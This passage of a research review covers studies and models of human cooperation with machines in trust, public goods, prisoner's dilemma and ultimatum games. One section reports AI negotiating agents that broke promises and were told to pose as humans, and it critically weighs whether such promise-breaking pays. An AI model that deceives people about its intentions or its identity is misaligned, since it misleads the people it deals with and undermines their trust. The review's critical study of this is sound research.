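People who weren't told who would receive the machine's money treated it about the same as a machine that kept its earnings. When people were told that another participant would receive the money, the gap between how they treated the machine and how they treated a human partner shrank by roughly two thirds. It did not close completely, even though a person benefited in both cases. People were no more generous when the money went to the programmer, so it made little difference whether the recipient had done any work.

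Von Schenk and colleagues conclude from a follow-up survey of 150 people that people form self-serving beliefs when they do not know who gets the machine's earnings. This explanation has limits, because Karpus and colleagues found that people still exploited an AI agent in the trust game when its earnings went to an institution.

These results also affect how to interpret lost welfare. If nobody receives the machine's payoff, a person who takes 100 points instead of 70 from it in the trust game harms no one and increases the money that people receive. Adding the machine's points to total welfare then counts a loss that no person suffers. If the machine acts for a customer or a company, the loss is real, and honestly telling people whom the machine represents may reduce it.

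### Reward and punishment together

Sanctions can also raise people's cooperation with partners they believe to be machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. All the players were human, but some were led to believe that their three partners were machines, so any initial difference in cooperation came from this belief, not from how machines play.

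In some groups, members could pay after every round to reward each other, punish each other, or do either. The gap is how many fewer tokens people contributed when they believed their partners were machines.

| What members could do after a round | 95 percent confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with only the total known | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See individual contributions | 1.5 to 5.8 |
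| Reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Either sanction alone raised contributions, but people who believed they were playing with machines still contributed less than people who knew their partners were human. When members could use both sanctions, there was no longer clear evidence of this gap, partly because having both helped only where people believed they were playing with machines. Their contributions rose by 1.8 tokens compared with having one sanction. Contributions among people who knew their partners were human fell by 1 token, a change that could be due to chance.

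People hardly ever punished anyone, so frequent punishment cannot explain the result. Makovi and colleagues think the threat of punishment mattered. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three of them often gave less in the next round if they believed their partners were machines, apparently to see whether the rewards would continue. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the data, and it still needs a separate test.

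The results also don't show how people would respond to actual machines that reward and punish them. A language model might punish too often, as o3-mini seems to have done at high reasoning effort in the experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. People punished by such a model might retaliate instead of contributing more.

### Machines that imitate people and machines that seek profit

The penalty persists in repeated games, even when the machine plays like a person. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had 1,847 people play ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas against other people, an imitator or an optimiser. The imitator reproduced the recorded choices of human players in similar situations. The optimiser was a reinforcement learner trained against the imitator to maximise its own payoff. Participants knew which of the three they faced.

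Mutual cooperation gave each player 90 and mutual defection gave each 40, while a lone defector got 120 and its partner got nothing. The chance of another round was 40, 55 or 85 percent. Cooperation can be an equilibrium at all three values because the minimum is 37.5 percent, but it is risky at the two lower ones. If the partner is equally likely to always defect or to cooperate until the first defection, cooperating until the first defection earns more than always defecting only when the chance of another round is above 58 percent.

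The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, leaving out the first three repeated games. It also shows the best possible joint payoff (180) divided by the average joint payoff. Each cell gives the results for 40, 55 and 85 percent chances of another round.

| Partner | People's first-round cooperation | 180 ÷ joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 41% / 53% / 77% | 1.57 / 1.47 / 1.29 |
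| Imitator | 26% / 30% / 65% | 1.70 / 1.61 / 1.39 |
| Optimiser | 10% / 8% / 57% | 2.14 / 2.18 / 1.25 |

The imitator initially cooperated about as often as human players did, but people cooperated with it 11 to 23 points less. Copying human behaviour is therefore not enough to remove the penalty, at least when the machine cannot talk.

The optimiser never cooperated in the first round at the two lower values and always did at the highest, as the 58 percent threshold implies. People learned to defect against it in the short games. In the long games, they still began by defecting 43 percent of the time, although the optimiser always began by cooperating. They earned an average of 87 per round and the optimiser earned 56.

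A machine that seeks only profit can therefore end up in the same position as a cooperative one. The optimiser had learned from imitators of people playing with other people, not from people who knew they were playing with an optimiser. Blonski and colleagues calculate that someone facing an optimiser would do better to let the same algorithm decide for them in the short games, but to play for themselves in the long ones.

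### Should a machine be allowed to break its promises?

The case for allowing it rests on the cooperative agent's results. That agent kept every promise, but students broke 68 percent of theirs. By the estimate above, it earned 29 points per agreement, while the fair agent earned 38. Such losses would be hard to accept in an agent that negotiates for a customer, and its owner might replace it with a selfish one.

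But most of that difference came from the students, who broke fewer promises to the fair agent. If they had treated the fair agent the same way but it had kept all its promises, it would have earned 36 points instead of 38. Breaking promises directly earned the agent only about 2 points, so the argument for it depends mainly on the claim that broken promises made students more cooperative, which only a correlation supports.

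An agent can also protect itself without breaking a promise. It can decline to promise when it doubts its partner, or say that it has not decided. In repeated games it can announce in advance, much as S# does, that it will stop cooperating if its partner defects, so that doing so keeps its word.

In a one-round game, the agent has fewer options because it cannot wait to see what its partner does. A person who hears that the agent is undecided may well defect. The fair agent's ability to reach agreements probably depended on sounding more certain than it was, so an honest version might win less cooperation. The size of that loss would be worth knowing before anyone chose the dishonest version.

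The experiment was also too short to show how people respond once they know that the agents sometimes break promises. Each student met ten agents, and a fair agent broke fewer than one promise in ten, so many students would have met at most one broken promise. If the same model dealt with millions of people, they would learn from each other that it sometimes breaks promises. They would then trust all its promises less, including the ones it would have kept.

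Telling people that their partner is an AI reduces the problem but does not solve it, because they may still not know that its promises are unreliable. Wang and colleagues told the agents to behave as a human and not to reveal that they were AI assistants, although the experimenters told half the students the truth. Outside an experiment, an agent with the same instructions would deceive people about what it is as well as about what it will do.

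Researchers could test this directly by giving several groups the same fair agent and changing only how it makes and keeps promises. One version could behave as in the original experiment, another could keep every promise, and a third could promise only when it had already decided to cooperate. If people cooperated as much with the honest versions, designers would have no reason to let the agent break promises.

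## Mixed populations: whether fair and reciprocal rules spread

A fair or reciprocal rule can raise a group's earnings and still disappear if selfish rivals earn more by exploiting it. Researchers study this with evolutionary models, in which players copy rules that earn more than average. The standard version is the replicator equation. If a share x of a population follows a rule, then

rate of change of x = x · (average payoff of the rule − average payoff of the population)

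In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator earns 3x on average when a share x of the population cooperates, and a defector earns 1 + 4x. Defectors earn more at every value of x, so cooperation dies out. In a population that starts with 90 percent cooperators, average earnings fall from 2.89 per player to 1.

### A rule with two aims

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, had learning rules, rather than single moves, compete. Two players meet in a long repeated game. Each player's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are two such strategies. At each learning step, a player considers changing one of the probabilities by up to 0.1.

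A selfish learner accepts the change only if it raises its own payoff. The rival rule is fairness-mediated team learning, or team learning for short. A team learner sometimes accepts only changes that raise the two players' joint payoff, and at other times only changes that narrow the gap between them. It pursues the joint payoff with probability

ω = exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

where σ is its tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, it pursues the joint payoff every time if there is no gap, 61 percent of the time if the gap is 0.1, and 14 percent of the time if the gap is 0.2.

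In the main test, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. About 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating, and most of the rest defected. Most pairs of one selfish learner and one team learner cooperated.

Team learning can lead to cooperation even if both players begin by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal at first, so the team learner tries to raise the joint payoff and starts to cooperate occasionally. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2. This makes the payoffs unequal, so the team learner now favours changes that reduce the difference, such as cooperating less after the partner has defected. Its cooperation therefore comes to depend on what the partner does. A selfish partner that cooperates once loses 1, but gains 2 more in the next round if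 the team learner responds by cooperating. The partner benefits from cooperating once doing so raises the team learner's chance of cooperating by more than one half.

A learner needs to pursue both the joint payoff and equality. McAvoy and colleagues found that a learner that pursued only the joint payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. A learner that pursued only equality got equal but low payoffs. One that combined equality with its own payoff did about as well as a selfish learner.

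### Why selfish learners can die out

In every game McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much as the team learner it was paired with. Selfish learning can still go extinct because selfish learners earn so little when paired with each other. The table gives approximate payoffs in the main test after a long period of learning.

| | Paired with a team learner | Paired with a selfish learner |
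|---|---|---|
| **Team learner earns** | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| **Selfish learner earns** | close to 1 | less than 0.1 |

A rare team learner in a selfish population earns close to 1, while the selfish majority earns less than 0.1. Players therefore copy team learning, and it took over in simulations where it started with a share of one in a thousand.

The result depends on how long players learn before anyone compares their earnings. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning wins, because the team learner has lost earnings through its early generosity and its partner hasn't yet responded. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is already common tends to win. After about 60 steps, team learning wins whatever its starting share. It can win with fewer steps if players deal only with a few neighbours, since team learners then meet each other more often.

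The outcome also depends on the game.

| Game | Two selfish learners | At least one team learner | Rule that wins in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mostly defect | Mostly cooperate, or take turns if that pays more | Team learning |
| Stag hunt | May miss the best outcome | Do better on average, but can still get stuck | Team learning |
| Chicken, steady cooperation best | One often cooperates while the other defects | Mostly cooperate | Team learning |
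| Chicken, taking turns best | Usually reach the highest joint payoff, often unequally | Take turns | Selfish learning can survive |
| Hero game | Reach the highest joint payoff, often unequally | Take turns | Selfish learning can survive |

In the hero game, both players gain by choosing different actions but disagree about who should take which. Selfish learners reach an unequal split without losing any joint payoff. Evolution in these models depends only on a rule's average payoff, so team learning gains no advantage from dividing the same total more evenly. Fairness spreads in these models because it protects learners while they search for a higher total.

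In the stag hunt, even two team learners who are both hunting alone may continue to do so, because their joint payoff falls if only one of them switches to hunting the stag. An altruistic driver can get stuck in a congestion game for the same reason.

McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ for each game, mostly by choosing the value that earned the team learner the most, though they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. Their rule also requires a player to judge whether a change would raise the partner's payoff, which selfish learning does not. The team learner also faced only one kind of rival. A partner that always defects would not learn to cooperate, but it could gain little by exploiting the team learner. In the main test, each unreturned act of cooperation widens the payoff gap by 3, so a team learner with σ = 0.1 should end up cooperating in only a few percent of rounds.

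### How people treat a greedy partner

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Christian Hilbe and others, in which 60 German students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing it was a program. Players earned 30 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator nothing.

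The program followed a strategy that tied the two players' payoffs together. In its strongly extortionate form, the student's gain over the mutual-defection payoff was a third of the program's. In its strongly generous form, the student's loss relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff was a third of the program's. In both cases, students earned the most by always cooperating, and the incentive to do so was about the same size.

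| Program | Student always defects (student / program) | Student always cooperates (student / program) | Cooperation, first three rounds | Cooperation, last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 10 / 10 cents | 19 / 37 cents | 31% | 33% |
| Strongly generous | 22 / 7 cents | 30 / 30 cents | 31% | 85% |

The students learned to cooperate only with the generous program, as a team learner does in simulations, whereas a selfish learner would learn to cooperate with both programs. With milder versions of both, overall cooperation was 40 and 65 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

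The data are good evidence against purely selfish learning in this game, although each strong version had only 16 participants. They are weaker evidence for team learning, because a student who disliked being behind or wanted to punish a greedy partner would have behaved in much the same way. McAvoy and colleagues add that the difference disappeared in a related experiment where participants knew they were playing against a computer. Concern for fairness seems to weaken when the partner is a machine, as it did in the one-to-one experiments in the previous section.

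### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Team learning reacts to payoffs. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that reacts to motives, which it infers from behaviour. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Player i values an outcome by

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ · Rⱼ

where R is a player's material payoff and Bᵢⱼ is the probability, in i's judgement, that player j has this same utility function. A reciprocator that is certain about its partner values the partner's payoff as much as its own. One that is certain its partner is selfish ignores the partner's payoff.

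After each action, the player updates B by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability it had given each type by the probability that a partner of that type would have acted that way. The basic contest has three types: reciprocators, selfish players and unconditional altruists. A reciprocator starts by assigning a probability of 50 percent to its own type and 25 percent to each of the others.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. A reciprocator gives if 3B > 1, or B > 1/3. For the table, we assume that one action in 40 is a mistake.

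| What has happened | Bob's probability that Alice is a reciprocator | Bob's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | Give |
| Alice refuses | 5% | Refuse |
| Bob refuses, then Alice refuses | 66% | Give |
| Alice gives | 66% | Give |
| Alice gives, Bob gives, then Alice refuses | 50% | Give |

Alice's refusal in the second row is probably selfish, because a reciprocator would have given. In the third row, Bob's own refusal made him look selfish, so a reciprocator in Alice's place would also have refused. Tit-for-tat treats these two refusals alike. In the last row, one earlier gift is enough for Bob to forgive a refusal as a likely mistake.

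To interpret a refusal, Bob has to know what Alice thinks of him, which depends on what she thinks he thinks of her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this endless chain by keeping one set of beliefs for each group of players who saw the same events. Bob works out what Alice believes from what both of them have seen.

### The contest and its limits

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first used a program that creates a new game for every encounter, with two or three players and varying costs, benefits and numbers of options. Tit-for-tat could not take part because the moves in these games have no labels. Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists competed in populations of ten. In each generation, one player copied another's type, usually that of a high earner, or occasionally switched type at random.

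Selfish players won if each pair met only once or twice in private. With three or more meetings, reciprocators became the most common type. With nine meetings, they stayed the most common until nearly 30 percent of actions were mistakes. Reciprocators also outcompeted players who tried to keep total payoffs equal.

Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, provided others watched. If everybody observed every encounter, reciprocators succeeded even when more than 20 percent of actions were mistaken, but selfish players took over once about 7.5 percent of observations were wrong. Mistaken observations do more harm because they leave players with different opinions while each believes that the others saw the same thing, whereas everyone sees a mistaken action and can interpret it in the same way.

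In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the competitors included tit-for-tat, a more generous version of it, win-stay-lose-shift, extortionate strategies and permanent defection. Without the reciprocator, cooperation broke down once more than 10 percent of actions were mistakes. Adding it allowed cooperation to survive at two to three times that error rate, and with smaller benefits from cooperating. The reciprocator did well whether players moved simultaneously or in turn, whereas the most successful fixed strategy depended on the order of moves.

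These contests gave the reciprocator a considerable advantage, because its list of possible types included every type that took part. It never had to deal with an unfamiliar kind of player, whereas a machine that constantly meets people would. The reciprocator also needs to know how each available action would have affected the other players' payoffs.

The method can also require a lot of computation. The number of belief sets grows in proportion to the number of players if all encounters are private or all are public, but it can reach 2ᴺ for N players if different groups observe different encounters. That is 1,024 sets for ten players and more than a billion for thirty.

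A less obvious drawback of the utility function is that B measures whether a partner is a reciprocator, not whether the partner is kind. An altruist who gives to everybody, including known defectors, is clearly not a reciprocator, so a reciprocator that recognises one stops valuing the altruist's payoff. A machine built this way could exploit the most generous people it deals with.

### Machines that never change their behaviour

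Models of mixed populations usually treat people as players who copy more successful players, and machines as players with fixed behaviour. *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) adds such machines to one-round games. In its basic model, humans copy only other humans.

In the prisoner's dilemma, machines do not change where the population ends up, because defection has a higher payoff against any mixture of partners. In the stag hunt, the example payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 0.6 for a lone defector and −0.2 for its partner. Cooperation then has the higher payoff if more than a third of partners cooperate. If machines that always cooperate make up a third of the population, the humans all learn to cooperate from almost any starting point, which removes their worst equilibrium,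 where they all get 0. If machines that always defect make up two thirds, the humans all learn to defect from almost any starting point.

In Chicken, which biologists call the snowdrift game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1.2, and the cooperator earns 0.5. Cooperating earns more than defecting only when fewer than 71 percent of partners cooperate, so cooperative machines replace human cooperators. These payoffs produce the results in the table.

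| Machines' share of the population | Humans cooperating / human payoff, machines always defect | Humans cooperating / human payoff, machines always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% / 0.86 | 71% / 0.86 |
| 20% | 89% / 0.86 | 64% / 0.86 |
| 29% | 100% / 0.86 | 60% / 0.86 |
| 50% | 100% / 0.75 | 43% / 0.86 |
| 71% | 100% / 0.64 | 0% / 0.86 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that a minority of defecting machines can bring about full human cooperation in this game, but the humans earn no more as a result. They cooperate because, with so many defectors, defecting no longer earns more than cooperating. Above 29 percent, additional defecting machines only reduce human earnings. The human cooperation rate is therefore a poor guide to welfare in mixed populations.

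These results assume that people follow payoffs closely. Guo and colleagues also simulated humans who copy machines as well as each other and give little weight to payoffs. Cooperative machines then raised human cooperation in all three games, and in Chicken they were more effective than defecting machines. A designer would have to know how people learn before choosing between cooperative and defecting machines.

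### Fair proposers and strict responders

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models an ultimatum game in which nobody changes roles, as when employers always make the offers. The model has 100 human proposers, who offer either 50 or 10 percent of the sum, and 100 human responders, who either insist on half or accept 10 percent. Each human copies successful players in the same role, including machines.

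Song and colleagues compared three kinds of machine. The first always offers half, and the second always insists on half. The third, a discriminating proposer, offers 10 percent to responders who would accept it and half to those who insist on half.

When humans copy each other almost regardless of earnings, a single strict responder is enough to make fair play dominant in both roles. The table covers the case where they nearly always copy whoever earns more. Its last column is calculated from the model's payoffs, starting from a population in which every human offers and accepts 10 percent.

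| Machine | Number reported as sufficient | Share of its role | Number above which fairness starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair proposer | None | – | None |
| Strict responder | 58 | 37% | 80 |
| Discriminating proposer | 8 | 7% | 25 |

Fair proposers fail to spread fairness because they offer tolerant responders as much as strict ones. Responders then have no reason to become strict, so low offers continue to succeed. Strict responders, by contrast, make low offers risky. Discriminating proposers reward strictness by offering strict responders more, and once human responders insist on half, human proposers have to offer it.

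The reported numbers are lower than those in the last column because they are averages over unlimited time, in which rare sequences of unprofitable choices can move a population. With 58 strict responders, a low offer still earns 0.9 · 100/158 = 0.57 on average, compared with 0.5 for a fair one. At this strength of selection, each step is about a thousand times as likely to be towards low offers as towards fair ones. The ranking of the machines is more reliable than the numbers 58 and 8.

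Strict machines also cause losses before they change anything. With 58 of them among 158 responders, 37 percent of low offers fail, and each failure loses the whole sum. Discriminating proposers avoid this loss, but they need to know in advance what each person will accept, and they give the least to people who ask for the least. Song and colleagues assume perfect knowledge and leave the effect of errors to later work.

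### When people leave the work to machines

*The art of compensation* (2022) models groups of machines with fixed strategies and humans who adapt to their own gains. They play the collective-risk dilemma, in which players may lose whatever they did not contribute if the group misses its target. The humans contribute less when the machines contribute enough to reach the target, and more when the machines fall short and the risk is high.

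Suppose two people and two machines each have 10 tokens and the group must collect 20. If each machine gives all 10, the target is already met, and a person who gives anything loses it for no benefit. If each machine gives 5, the people have to give 5 each. When missing the target carries a 90 percent risk of losing everything, a person who expects the other to give 5 has reason to do the same, because giving 5 leaves 5 for certain, while a person who gives nothing can expect to keep only 1. At a 30 percent risk, a person who gives nothing can expect to keep 7, which is more than the 5 left after giving, so the target is missed.

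Generous machines can thus make a group more successful while making its human members less cooperative. This works if the machines are cheap and reliable, but fails if they break down after people have stopped contributing or if somebody else has to pay for what they give. In the game of Chicken, by contrast, cooperative machines replace human effort, and human earnings do not rise until the machines make up more than 71 percent of the population.

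### Agents that copy the person they deal with

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami looked for a way to keep players from using machines as an excuse to free-ride. Their model compares three policies for agents in a public goods game. Neither requiring agents to always cooperate nor letting players control them achieved this, but agents that copy a player's choice made it easier for cooperation to evolve.

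A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a group has five members and contributions are multiplied by r before everyone shares them. A player who contributes 1 gets back r/5, so contributing pays only if r is above 5. Agents that always contribute don't change this, because they add the same amount to a free-rider's payoff as to a contributor's. If a share ρ of the other four members copies the player, contributing brings in 4ρ more contributions, and the condition becomes

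r > 5/(1 + 4ρ)

The required multiplier falls to 2.5 if one of the four players is a copying agent, and to 1.67 if two are. Copying agents work like tit-for-tat without the delay, because a player who defects loses the agents' contributions in the same round.

That is also the model's least realistic feature, because an agent must know or predict a person's choice before the round ends, and it cannot copy several people who choose differently. *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), a university news article, presents the agents as overriding natural human greed, but the players were simulated. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes the result more cautiously, as a mechanism to be tested in groups of people and machines.

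### What happens with real people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment that comes close to testing whether a machine that follows a fixed rule changes what people contribute. People played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups that included a bot. The bot always cooperated, cooperated conditionally or free-rode, and the experimenters described it to participants as either a human or an AI.

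Average contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 in all versions. They were higher with the bot that always cooperated and lowest with the conditional one, but the differences were small. Labelling the bot as human raised contributions by only a few tokens. The experiment therefore found no clear tendency for people to give less when a machine gives more, but it also found that people did not imitate the bot strongly enough for one cooperative machine to raise a group's contributions.

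This is not a direct test of the compensation model, because the game had no target that a machine could meet for the group. Participants also saw only anonymous totals, which made a single bot's behaviour hard to pick out. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025) uses the game with a target, but it studies people who hand their decisions to an agent, not people who adjust to machines around them.

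Where machines sit in a network and whether people can identify them also seem to affect cooperation. According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a few undercover bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation in a network, especially if they are spread out and deal with different people. Groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups made up only of people. When participants knew that bots were present but not which players they were, cooperation rose slightly among the bots' immediate neighbours but not significantly across the whole network. The evolutionary models above cannot reproduce this difference because their human players respond only to a partner's actions, not to whether the partner is a bot.
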